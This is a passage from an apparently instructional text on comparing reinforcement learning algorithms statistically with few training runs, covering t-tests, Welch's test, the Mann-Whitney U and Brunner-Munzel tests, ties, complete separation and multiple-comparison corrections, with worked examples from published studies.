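B's results have improved, but the t-test no longer gives evidence that B is better. One run that lies a very large distance $x$ above the others raises the average of $n$ runs by $x/n$. It also raises the sample variance to about $x^2/n$, which makes the standard error about $x/n$. The gap and its standard error are then both about $x/n$, so t approaches 1 as $x$ grows.

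The t-test's result is correct under its assumptions. A normal distribution can produce four scores between 3400 and 3700 and a fifth of 13,800 only if its standard deviation is in the thousands, and with that much spread, five runs give a poor estimate of the mean. But the normality assumption is wrong here. Four clustered runs and one far away suggest two kinds of outcome, and every run of B still beats every run of A. A test that uses only the order of the scores would give the same result before and after the change. The extreme run also shrinks Cohen's d, because it inflates the standard deviation used to divide the gap between the means.

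In practice the extreme run is more often a collapse. If A's worst run falls from 2900 to −7100, B's lead is again 2500 points and t is again 1.2. If B's worst run falls from 3400 to −6600, A leads by 1500 points on average, although the other four runs of B beat all of A's. Whether that makes A the better algorithm depends on what a user needs. Someone who must deploy whatever a single training run produces may care a great deal about a one-in-five risk of collapse. The t-test compares only the means, and with five runs, one of them a collapse, it gives weak evidence even about those.

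### Equal variances

The returns of two algorithms rarely have equal variance, and a new method's main selling point may be steadier results. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained SAC and another algorithm, TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah and found that TD3's standard deviation was only 15% larger. Tanaka and Mahmood measured a larger difference on control tasks with returns between 0 and 1000, where the average standard deviation was about 112 points for PPO and 40 for TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model of its environment.

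The damage from unequal variances depends on how many runs each group has. In *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, de Winter (2013) simulated groups of two to five normal observations, with 100,000 repetitions per condition and a significance level of 0.05. When one group had four times the standard deviation of the other and each had three observations, Student's test had a false positive rate of 8.3% and Welch's test 5.5%. With five observations from the steady group and two from the variable one, the rates rose to 27.1% for Student's test and 10.4% for Welch's. With two from the steady group and five from the variable one, they were 1.4% and 4.1%.

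Student's test fails so badly in the lopsided case because the pooled variance comes mostly from the larger, steadier group, while most of the uncertainty in the difference between means comes from the two scattered observations. Researchers could easily end up with this design by running their own stable algorithm five times and a compute-heavy, erratic baseline twice. Running both algorithms the same number of times removes most of the risk.

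Statisticians disagree about whether Welch's test should be the default. *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (2017) argues that equal variances are rare in psychology and that testing for them first often fails. Colas and colleagues also recommend Welch's test for reinforcement learning. De Winter advised against it for extremely small samples because it loses power. Its degrees of freedom are random because they are calculated from the sample variances (Derrick, Toher and White, *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust*, 2016). Even if two algorithms are equally variable, their sample variances will usually differ by chance, which lowers the degrees of freedom. In de Winter's simulations with two observations per group, the degrees of freedom averaged 1.41, compared with 2 for Student's test.

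De Winter later found, in *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"* (2025), that Welch's test gives too many false positives for skewed data with unequal group sizes. He also doubts that the case it protects against, equal means with unequal variances, is common, because groups with different variances usually have different means too. That is plausible for training runs, since a change that narrows the spread by preventing failures also raises the average.

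With five runs per algorithm, Student's and Welch's tests have nearly the same power. In de Winter's simulations, Student's test detected a true gap of two standard deviations 79.0% of the time, and Welch's test 76.7%. Welch's test is the better default at five runs because it protects against unequal variances with little loss of power. At two runs the loss is severe, with power for a gap of five standard deviations falling from 72% with Student's test to 41% with Welch's.

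### An unbounded, continuous scale

A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, but most returns do. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a common set of simulated control tasks, every return lies between 0 and 1000. A normal curve with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 100 would put 31% of runs above the maximum. Real scores cluster just below the limit, with a tail toward lower scores, and their spread shrinks as the mean approaches the limit. Limits on returns therefore break both the normality and equal-variance assumptions.

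Experimenters sometimes create the boundary themselves. Patterson and colleagues trained the EQRC algorithm on Mountain Car and ended episodes after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The shorter limits gave higher average returns and much less variation between runs, because they cut off the worst scores. With a limit of 200 steps, no episode can score below −200, so an agent that needs 250 steps would get the same score as one that needs 450.

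Success rates cannot exceed 1. If every run succeeds, the sample standard deviation is zero and a t-based interval for the mean shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* avoids this by using Wilson intervals, which are designed for proportions. When all 50 seeds reach the second phase of a task in most episodes, the interval for the probability that a new seed will do so runs from 92.9% to 100%. If there were only five seeds and all succeeded, the interval would run from 57% to 100%.

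Ordinary returns can also have zero spread, as in the identical Atari episodes of Li and Shi. They use Welch's test if both groups vary and the Mann-Whitney test if only one does. If neither varies, they report no p-value. This avoids dividing by zero but does not fix the pseudo-replication.

### The case for using it anyway

Textbooks have come close to banning t-tests with only five runs. Sidney Siegel, who wrote an influential book on nonparametric statistics, argued in 1957 that with samples as small as six, researchers had no alternative to nonparametric methods unless they knew the exact shape of the population. De Winter tested that advice with simulations. The table gives the share of his simulated Student's t-tests that were significant when the data were normal with equal variances.

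| True gap, in standard deviations | 2 per group | 3 per group | 5 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 16.1% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 46.4% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 94.7% | 100% |

The false positive rates in the first row stay at 5% even with two observations per group. Small samples reduce power but do not in themselves invalidate the test. Strong skew did not invalidate it either. With three observations per group from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, Student's test had a false positive rate of 3.4%.

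The two-sample t-test was robust here for two reasons. Both groups came from the same distribution, so the difference between their averages was equally likely to be positive or negative, and the skew cancelled. An extreme observation also inflates the standard error, as the 13,800 run did, which makes the test less likely to reject. Neither effect fully protects a one-sample t-test, which compares one group with a fixed number. Its false positive rate on the same lognormal data was 15.3%. A researcher who tests five runs against a published score or a human benchmark therefore has less protection against false positives.

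De Winter's two-group simulations always used the same type of distribution for both groups, and never one with two peaks. They therefore don't cover comparisons between an algorithm that sometimes collapses and one that never does. Later simulations do, and their false positive rates are less reassuring.

De Winter also warns that significant results from small samples are less reliable. Suppose that half the ideas a field tests have no effect and the other half improve the mean by one standard deviation. With two observations per group, only 65% of significant results are real improvements, because ideas that work produce significant results hardly more often than ideas with no effect do. With 100 per group, the figure is 95%. By the same calculation, it is about 85% with five runs per algorithm.

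## The Mann-Whitney U test on a handful of runs

The t-test no longer gave evidence for B when B's best run rose from 3800 to 13,800. The Mann-Whitney U test gives the same result for both versions of the data because it uses only the order of the scores. Frank Wilcoxon proposed an equivalent test in 1945 but gave only a few points of the distribution behind its p-values. Mann and Whitney worked out the distribution in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger* (1947) and tabulated it for sample sizes of up to eight per group. The test is also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test.

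### Counting pairs or adding ranks

Pairing each of the five runs of A with each of the five runs of B gives 25 pairs. U is the number of pairs that the lower-ranked algorithm wins. In the invented data, A wins no pairs, so U = 0.

Ranks give the same number. Sort the ten scores together, give the lowest rank 1 and the highest rank 10, and let $R_A$ be the sum of A's ranks. The number of pairs that A wins is then

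$$U_A = R_A - \frac{n_A(n_A+1)}{2}.$$

The formula works because a run's rank is one more than the number of runs below it. Ranked alone, A's five runs would have ranks 1 to 5, which add up to 15. Each pair in which a run of B lies below a run of A adds 1 to that sum and counts as a win for A. In the invented data, A holds ranks 1 to 5, so $U_A = 15 - 15 = 0$. The wins of A and B always add up to 25, and U is the smaller of the two win counts.

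### The exact distribution

If both algorithms have the same distribution of scores and no two scores are equal, then all $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways to assign five of the ten ranks to A are equally likely, whatever the shape of the distribution. The p-value is the fraction of these arrangements that are at least as lopsided as the observed one. A test that computes its p-value by such counting, without an approximation, is called an exact test.

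Only one arrangement gives A no wins, and only one gives it a single win (ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). Two give it two wins. Listing arrangements soon becomes tedious, and Mann and Whitney used a recurrence instead. Let $N_{n,m}(u)$ be the number of arrangements in which $n$ runs of A win $u$ pairs against $m$ runs of B. If the highest score belongs to A, that run beats all $m$ runs of B, and the other runs of A must win $u - m$ pairs. If it belongs to B, removing it does not change A's wins. Therefore

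$$N_{n,m}(u) = N_{n-1,m}(u-m) + N_{n,m-1}(u).$$

For five runs against five, this gives the following counts. The two-sided p-value is twice the cumulative count divided by 252.

| U | Arrangements with exactly this U | With this U or less | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 7 | 19 | 0.151 |

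An algorithm can therefore lose at most two of the 25 pairs and still be significantly better at the 0.05 level. The p-value can take only certain values, and 0.05 is not one of them, so the false positive rate at that level is 8/252, or 3.2%.

### One run of B collapses

Now suppose B's worst run scores 500 instead of 3400, so that B's scores are 500, 3500, 3600, 3700 and 3800. That run loses to all five runs of A, and the other four still beat them all. A wins five pairs, so U = 5 and the p-value is 38/252 = 0.151, which means that one failed run has made B's clearly significant lead no longer significant.

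B still wins 20 of the 25 pairs, or 80%. This share estimates the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of B beats a random run of A, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$P(B > A) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(B = A).$$

Some fields call the share of pairs an algorithm wins A12, and Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, uses AUC, a term from the evaluation of classifiers. For the algorithm that wins more pairs, this share is $1 - U/(n_A n_B)$.

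B's mean has dropped from 3600 to 3020, which is below A's 3100. A t-test on these data gives t = −0.13 and a p-value of about 0.9. This does not conflict with the Mann-Whitney result, because that test concerns how often B wins, while the t-test compares average returns. B is a good choice for someone who trains a single agent and wants the better one, since it wins four times out of five, but A would give a higher total return over hundreds of agents if these ten runs are typical.

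The size of the collapse affects the mean but not U. If the failed run had scored 2800, B would average 3480, but U would still be 5. U can also be the same whether B has one very bad run or A has one very good one. If none of B's runs had collapsed and A's best run had scored 9000, A would again win five pairs and the p-value would again be 0.151, with a mean of 4240 for A and 3600 for B.

### Three null hypotheses

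Textbooks and papers give at least three null hypotheses for this test: that the two distributions are identical, that their medians are equal, and that a random run of A has a 50% chance of beating a random run of B. If the distributions differ only by a shift, so that B's scores are A's plus a constant, all three are equivalent to each other and to equal means. They are no longer equivalent when the distributions have different shapes, for example when one algorithm sometimes collapses and the other never does.

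Mann and Whitney set out to test the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. The exact p-value is exact only under that hypothesis, because the 252 arrangements are equally likely if the distributions are identical but generally not otherwise. The shared distribution can be skewed or have two peaks. In *deep-significance*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) drew both samples from the same distribution, and the test's error rate stayed near 5% for all four shapes they tried.

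The Mann-Whitney U test is a test of medians only if the two distributions have the same shape. It is widely described as one, including in Colas and colleagues' guide for reinforcement learning and in *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*. Suppose A scores 1000 in 40% of its runs, 3100 in 20% and 3200 in 40%, while B scores 3000 in 40%, 3100 in 20% and 5000 in 40%. Both medians are 3100, but B scores higher in 66% of pairs of runs, counting ties as half, and with enough runs the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* collects real and constructed counter-examples. *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians* (Hart, 2001) warns medical researchers that differences in spread can matter as well.

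Grendár argues for the third hypothesis, the 50% chance, because of what the test can detect, and calls identical distributions "erroneously too broad". A test is consistent against an alternative if its power approaches 100% as the number of observations grows. Mann and Whitney proved their test consistent when one distribution lies above the other throughout. In 1951 David van Dantzig extended the result to every case in which the chance of winning differs from 50%, and showed that at small enough significance levels the test is consistent only in those cases. At those levels, adding runs therefore won't make the test reliably detect a difference between two algorithms that have very different spreads but an even chance of winning.

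But a test that detects only departures from 50% can still have the wrong false positive rate when the chance is 50%. Suppose all of A's runs score close to 3100, and each run of B scores either 2000 or 4000 with equal probability. A run of A then has a 50% chance of beating a run of B. Each run of B beats all five runs of A or none of them, so five runs of B amount to five coin tosses. The test rejects only if all five land on the same side, which has probability 2/32. Its false positive rate is therefore 6.3%, twice the 3.2% for identical distributions.

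Grendár's simulation shows the same effect in large samples. He drew 1,000 observations each from two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, and repeated this 10,000 times. The share of pairs won averaged 0.500, as he predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.0155, close to the 0.0158 expected for the share of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. The usual formula, which assumes identical distributions, gives 0.0129. An ordinary Mann-Whitney test with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore reject in roughly 11% of such experiments. With equal group sizes, this is about the highest rejection rate possible in large samples. The share of pairs won is an average over different ways of matching the runs one to one, so it cannot vary more than the share won in a single matching, which varies like the share of heads in coin tosses.

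*How do my distributions differ* (2026) states the null hypothesis as a 50% chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other, and says that the test requires no assumptions because it is distribution-free. That is true if the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, but not if it is a 50% chance of winning. The disagreement is partly about words, because the same p-value can go with many different sets of assumptions, as Fay and Proschan point out in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test*. For training runs, a small p-value is good evidence that the two distributions differ. It is also evidence that one algorithm wins more often, but the stated error rate for that conclusion is only approximate.

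A researcher needs to assume that the two distributions have the same shape and spread to draw conclusions about medians, but not to test whether the distributions are identical. This limits a common objection to the test, which Sigaud raises in his lecture slides, *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*. He lists "same shape and spread" as an assumption of the test, marks it as wrong for reinforcement learning, and recommends Welch's t-test. When Colas and colleagues simulated pairs of distributions with equal medians, they counted every rejection as an error, although in some of those pairs draws from one distribution really were higher more often.

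### The Brunner-Munzel test

The Brunner-Munzel test is designed for the 50% hypothesis when shapes differ. It relates to the Mann-Whitney test much as Welch's test relates to Student's, since it estimates the variation of each group separately. For each run, count the share of the other algorithm's runs that it beats. Let $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ be the sample variances of these shares within each algorithm, and let $\hat{p}$ be the share of all pairs that B wins. The statistic is

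$$t = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/2}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}},$$

and its p-value comes from Student's t-distribution, with degrees of freedom from a formula like Welch's.

In the collapsed data, each run of A beats one of B's five runs, so A's shares are all 0.2 and $s_A^2 = 0$. B's shares are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so $s_B^2 = 0.2$. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.2/5} = 0.2$, so $t = (0.8 - 0.5)/0.2 = 1.5$. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.21, which is somewhat weaker evidence than the Mann-Whitney test's p-value of 0.151.

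The test is awkward with five runs. In the calculation above, all the variation comes from one collapsed run. In the original data, where B wins every pair, both variances are zero and the statistic is undefined. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* (2012) noted that few software packages offered the test. Python's SciPy library now includes it, but its documentation recommends a permutation version when there are fewer than ten observations. *The robusTest package* (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022) offers a correction in R that also estimates the variance without assuming identical distributions. Its justification relies on large-sample theory, so it may also be unreliable with five runs.

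### Ties and approximate p-values

Continuous scores rarely tie, but success rates often do, as do returns that reach a ceiling or a time limit. Counting each tie as half a win corrects U but not the table of p-values, because tied scores produce fewer distinct arrangements. notstatschat's *Assumptions and testing* (2015) describes a 1999 comparison in which 11 software packages did not always agree, mainly because they handled ties differently. The example data came from rats balancing on a rotating cylinder, and 19 of the 24 values were identical. The post adds that a rank test isn't very attractive for such data either.

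The exact and approximate p-values can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Algorithm B succeeds in every episode in all five of its runs, while A's runs have success rates of 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. B wins 10 pairs and ties 15, so its share is 70%, counting each tie as half a win. Of the 252 ways to divide these ten scores into two groups of five, 112 put both imperfect runs in the same group, as happened here, so the exact p-value is 112/252 = 0.44. The normal approximation, corrected for ties and for continuity, gives 0.18. Neither is significant, but the approximation makes weak evidence look stronger. It treats U as nearly continuous, but with eight identical scores U can take only a few values.

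The normal approximation treats U as normal with mean $nm/2$ and variance $nm(n+m+1)/12$, which are 12.5 and 22.9 for five runs against five. Mann and Whitney found the distribution almost normal at eight against eight. The approximation is decent even at five against five if it includes a continuity correction, which shifts U by half a unit because U moves in steps. For U = 5, the corrected p-value is 0.144 and the exact one is 0.151. Without the correction, U = 3 gives 0.047, below the usual 0.05 threshold, when the exact p-value is 0.056.

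SciPy uses the exact method by default if there are no ties and at least one group has eight or fewer observations, and the approximation otherwise. Versions before 2021 always used the approximation. R's standard function also switches to the approximation when there are ties, and prints a warning. A researcher with tied scores and few runs is better off counting the arrangements of the actual scores, as in the example above, which takes a fraction of a second.

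### Which returns suit a rank test

The Mann-Whitney U test suits returns whose exact size means little. Many reward functions combine terms, such as a bonus for speed and a penalty for falling, on scales that their designers chose by hand. Taking logarithms of the scores can change the t-test's p-value but not U, which depends only on their order. The test also handles long tails and collapsed runs, because a disastrous run counts only as the lowest rank.

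Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) used the Mann-Whitney U test in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* to compare five methods that learn with help from an existing controller against SAC without such help, on four simulated tasks. They trained each method with 100 seeds on three tasks and 50 on the fourth, and scored each run by its average return over the last 200,000 of a million steps. They chose the test because the scores on two tasks had heavy lower tails from runs that crashed early, and on one of those tasks, an aircraft flying a circle, SAC's scores also had several peaks. A rank-based test uses only the order of the scores, so they write that it "survives both issues".

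They ran five tests per task, which could raise the chance of at least one false positive on a task to as much as 25%. So they applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of the five p-values by five, the next smallest by four, and so on.

SAC was clearly the worst method on the aircraft task, with an interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) of −6,099, while the weakest of the other five methods reached 3,211. On a simulated glass furnace, a method called IBRL scored 5,413 against SAC's 5,406, a lead of about 0.1%, and the corrected p-value was still below 0.01. With 100 seeds, the test can detect differences too small to matter. The table also prints significance marks beside interquartile means, although the test does not compare those means. A few of the marks rest on p-values just below 0.05, and a Brunner-Munzel test would be a useful check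 on those where the score distributions differ in shape.

The test is a poor choice when the average matters, for instance when each failed run costs money. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement Capabilities* (2024), a text on online experiments, warns against mindlessly replacing the t-test with it, because the two tests concern different hypotheses. The Mann-Whitney test also needs somewhat more data than the t-test when the scores are close to normal.

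Unlike means, win rates can also fail to rank three or more algorithms. Suppose that C scores 200, 400 or 900 with equal probability, D scores 100, 600 or 800, and E scores 300, 500 or 700. All three average 500, but C beats D in five of the nine pairs, D beats E in five of nine, and E beats C in five of nine. With enough runs, pairwise Mann-Whitney tests would find each algorithm significantly better than one rival and worse than the other.

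### Do shared seed numbers pair the runs?

The Mann-Whitney test treats the two sets of runs as independent. Many experimenters use the same seed numbers for every algorithm, and some then analyse the runs in pairs. Colas and colleagues consider runs of different algorithms unpaired, and Berthelot and colleagues also use the unpaired test.

In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) trained their method, AMSC, and its competitors with seeds 86 to 92. They paired the runs by seed, which gave seven differences. Their sign-flip test assumes that, if the methods are equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. Seven differences have $2^7 = 128$ combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed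 one.

As with the paired t-test, a shared seed pairs two runs only if it fixes something that affects both scores. Sigaud suggests doing this by giving the environment the same seed for both algorithms and the agents different seeds.

Pairing runs unnecessarily does not invalidate the sign-flip test. If two runs are independent and come from the same distribution, their difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the 128 combinations of signs for seven pairs are still equally likely. The test does lose power, because it ignores every comparison between runs with different seeds. Without pairing, seven runs against seven can be divided in 3,432 ways. With five pairs, the sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.063, the same minimum as the coin-toss test, so it can never reach significance at the 0.05 level. Using an unpaired test on runs whose scores do rise and fall together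 within a seed usually makes the test too cautious. Pairing therefore makes sense when the paired runs share something important and there are at least six seeds, and a researcher should decide whether to pair before seeing the scores.

On one of their benchmarks, Nath and colleagues compared AMSC's average performance during learning with that of 14 alternatives. Eleven of the 14 p-values are 0.016 (2/128), the lowest value that seven pairs allow. That value occurs whenever AMSC is ahead with every seed, so learning from scratch, which scored 0.22 against AMSC's 0.94, has the same p-value as MOSAIC, which scored 0.81. Nath and colleagues state that they did not adjust for multiple comparisons. A Holm-Bonferroni correction across the 14 tests would have raised even the smallest p-value to 0.22.

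## When every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other

In the invented data, B's worst run scored 3400 and A's best run scored 3300. No run of A beats any run of B, so U is 0. Statisticians call this pattern complete separation. No other ordering of the ten scores would favour B more, but how well the result supports a claim about B depends on the number of runs and on the exact claim.

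The name comes from logistic regression, a method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a number. Here it would predict, from a run's score $x$, whether the run belongs to B:

$$P(\text{B} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(x-c)}}.$$

The cutoff $c$ is the score at which both answers are equally likely, and $b$ is the steepness of the curve around it. Fitting the model finds the $b$ and $c$ that make the observed data most probable. With $c$ at 3350, all ten runs fall on the correct side of the cutoff, and the data have a probability of 0.20 if $b = 0.01$, 0.48 if $b = 0.02$ and 0.99 if $b = 0.1$. A steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of $b$ is infinite. It would be infinite even if B's worst run beat A's best run by a single point. Rank-based effect sizes have a related problem, because they reach the end of their scale when the runs separate and a wider gap doesn't change them.

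### The smallest p-value a test can give

Under complete separation, only two arrangements of the ranks are as lopsided as the observed one: the one with all of A's runs at the bottom, and its mirror image with all of them at the top. The exact two-sided Mann-Whitney p-value is therefore

$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{n_A+n_B}{n_A}}.$$

No result can produce a smaller one with the same numbers of runs, so this is the floor of the test.

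| Runs | Arrangements | Smallest two-sided p | Comparisons that a Bonferroni correction allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 6 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 against 5 | 56 | 0.036 | 1 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 against 6 | 924 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 10 against 10 | 184,756 | 0.000011 | 4,618 |

With three seeds per algorithm, a two-sided Mann-Whitney test can never reach p = 0.05, whatever the scores are, so it is clear before training starts that the test has no power at that level. Adding two runs of just one algorithm lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.036, which helps when one algorithm takes much less compute to train. Using a single run of the algorithm that needs more compute is impractical, because reaching 0.05 would take 39 runs of the other.

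With three runs against five, or four against four, the two-sided Mann-Whitney test is significant at the 0.05 level only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. If the order is reversed in one pair of runs, the p-value rises to 0.071 in the first case and 0.057 in the second.

The t-test has no such floor, because it assumes normal scores. With three runs of each algorithm and the same gap and spread as the invented data, it gave a p-value of 0.018, and a wider gap would have given a smaller one. If three runs of A scored around 3000 and three runs of B around 300,000, most readers would be convinced that the algorithms differ, and they would probably be right. But they would be convinced only because they know that runs of one algorithm seldom differ a hundredfold, which the order of the six scores doesn't show.

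Complete separation on several tasks can be combined into stronger evidence. In the CriPO experiment with three seeds, every CriPO run beat every GRPO run in two subject areas. Either area alone gives a p-value of 0.10. A joint test shuffles the labels within each area separately, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 arrangements. Only two of them rank all of one method's runs above all of the other's with the same method ahead in both areas, so the p-value is 2/400 = 0.005. This result supports a weaker conclusion, that the methods differ in at least one of the two areas.

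### Where the normal approximation goes wrong

With three runs per algorithm, the normal approximation gives U a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 5.25, so U = 0 is 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. This gives a p-value of 0.0495, just under the usual threshold, but the exact value is 0.10. SciPy's `ranksums` function uses this approximation without a continuity correction. Using it with three seeds therefore gives a significant result whenever every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other, which happens in 10% of comparisons between identical algorithms.

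The table gives the p-value for complete separation by each method.

| Runs per algorithm | Exact | Normal curve | Normal curve, continuity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.0495 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 0.0090 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The approximation gives a p-value that is too small for three runs and far too large for twenty. The case in the last row comes up in practice. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated fruit flies controlled by a network with the wiring of a real fly's nervous system, using 20 seeds per condition. They report both the approximate and the exact p-value for a complete separation of 20 against 20. The error doesn't matter at that size because both values are tiny, but with three seeds it determines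 whether the result counts as significant.

### Several comparisons at once

When a paper runs several tests, the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Comparing the corrected values with 0.05 keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 0.05. With five seeds per algorithm and every run of one beating every run of the other, the two-sided Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.0079. Corrected for six comparisons it is 0.048, which is still significant, but for seven it is 0.056.

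The Holm-Bonferroni correction is usually more lenient, but it doesn't help when every p-value is the smallest the test can give, because it still multiplies the smallest p-value by the full number of tests. An algorithm that completely separates from seven rivals with five seeds each would have no significant result after either correction. This is odd for the set as a whole, because if the seven comparisons were independent and all the algorithms identical, all seven would separate about twice in $10^{15}$ experiments. Bonferroni-type corrections assess the tests one by one and don't account for how many came out extreme.

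The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does give such credit. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the results with the $k$ smallest p-values. With five seeds per algorithm, results with the smallest possible p-value pass once they make up about 16% of all tests. With four seeds, they need to make up 57%. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related. It is weaker than Bonferroni's, since a researcher who accepts forty results this way should expect that up to two may be false.

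### Four runs and a one-sided test

*From Digital to Physical Reservoir Computing* (2026), by Visentin, Stölzle and colleagues, has 32 comparisons with four runs per side. It studies simulated soft robots that process signals. An input moves the robot's body, and a small trained layer computes the answer from the movement. The paper compares robots with optimised bodies against two baselines, on four tasks and at four sizes. One baseline optimises nothing, and the other optimises only the robot's controller and coordinate mapping.

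The tests are one-sided, which halves the smallest possible p-value to 1/70, or 0.0143. Of the 32 p-values, 21 equal this minimum, and Visentin and colleagues explain that no lower value is possible with four runs. They count 26 comparisons as significant at 0.05. With two-sided tests, only 21 would be significant, because the other five p-values would rise from 0.0286 to 0.057.

They mention no correction for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for 32 tests would require a p-value below 0.0016, about a ninth of the smallest these tests can produce, so no comparison could have been significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps all 26 significant results. The overall count is also persuasive without any correction. If optimisation had no effect, each one-sided test would be significant with probability 2/70, and 32 tests would produce about one significant result.

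When every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other, the Mann-Whitney p-value depends only on the number of runs, however large the gap. In recognising handwritten digits, the smallest optimised robot was 64.0% accurate and the partly optimised baseline 60.0%. Every optimised run beat every baseline run, so p = 0.0143. At the largest size the gap was wider, 71.3% against 60.6%, but the baseline's standard deviation was 12 points and its runs won four of the 16 pairwise comparisons, so p = 0.17. The higher p-value is appropriate, because the larger gap is weaker evidence that the optimised robots usually win, but the p-values alone would mislead a reader about where optimisation gained most.

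### What to do with runs that failed

Visentin and colleagues gave the worst rank to runs whose simulation diverged, and dropped a run only if it returned no number. They dropped one run of the partly optimised baseline, which left four runs against three and raised the smallest possible p-value to 1/35, or 0.0286. The comparison has exactly that p-value, because every remaining baseline run lost to every run of the other algorithm. Ranking the missing run last would have given 0.0143, so dropping it made the test more conservative here, because the run belonged to the losing algorithm. Their table of average scores also leaves out the diverged runs, so some averages and the corresponding p-values are based on different sets of runs.

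Dropping a failed run from the winning side has the opposite effect and can create a separation that isn't in the full data. When one run of B collapsed to 500 in the earlier example, the p-value was 0.151. If a researcher discards that run as a crash, B's remaining four runs all beat A's five, and the p-value falls to 2/126, or 0.016. If the algorithm caused the crash, the run is part of the performance being measured and should get the lowest rank. If a machine lost power, the researcher can repeat the run, preferably under a rule written down before training and applied to both algorithms.

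### Winning every pair

The smallest p-value the paired sign-flip test can give with $n$ pairs is $2/2^n$, which is 0.25 for three pairs and 0.0625 for five. This minimum falls more slowly than that of the unpaired test, which is already 0.0079 with five runs per algorithm.

In *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to decide which language-model agents in a team should receive messages from which others. They compare carefully chosen training tasks with randomly chosen ones. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of long household tasks, the chosen tasks led to a 51% success rate over four runs and the random ones to 45% over five. They ran no significance test on this benchmark because, they write, five paired runs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. An unpaired test of five runs against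 four could have reached 0.016, but only if every run of one method had beaten every run of the other. With standard deviations of 14 and 18 points around means six points apart, the runs overlapped. On a database benchmark with 11 paired runs, where the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, the chosen tasks raised the success rate by 5.8 points (p = 0.037).

In the lifelong-learning study by Nath and colleagues, a second benchmark of 16 grid-world tasks also produced mostly minimal p-values. Of the 14 tests of average performance during learning, 13 gave 0.016, the smallest value possible with seven pairs. The 95% intervals reported beside the p-values do distinguish the competing methods. The interval for the gain was 0.09 to 0.27 over a method that reuses old skills with learned weights, and 0.45 to 0.57 over learning from scratch. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests, a paired design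 needs at least ten seeds to reach significance when one algorithm wins every pair. An unpaired design needs at least six per algorithm, provided every run of one beats every run of the other.

Beating the other algorithm on every seed is easier than complete separation, because each run has to beat only the run with the same seed. For example, Cue-GRPO beat GRPO on every seed at 256 attempts, but at least one GRPO run matched or beat a Cue-GRPO run from a different seed.

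### One ranking, three p-values

The p-value of a sweep also depends on what the researcher specified before seeing the scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The paper compares three reward functions with three seeds each. The first rewards only answers that match the reference word for word. The other two give partial credit for overlapping words, and one of them also gives at least 0.1 for any well-formed answer. The table shows the share of exact matches, averaged over seven benchmarks, at each run's best checkpoint in the first 180 training steps.

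| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, at least 0.1 if well formed | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 |
| Partial credit only | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| Exact match only | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 |

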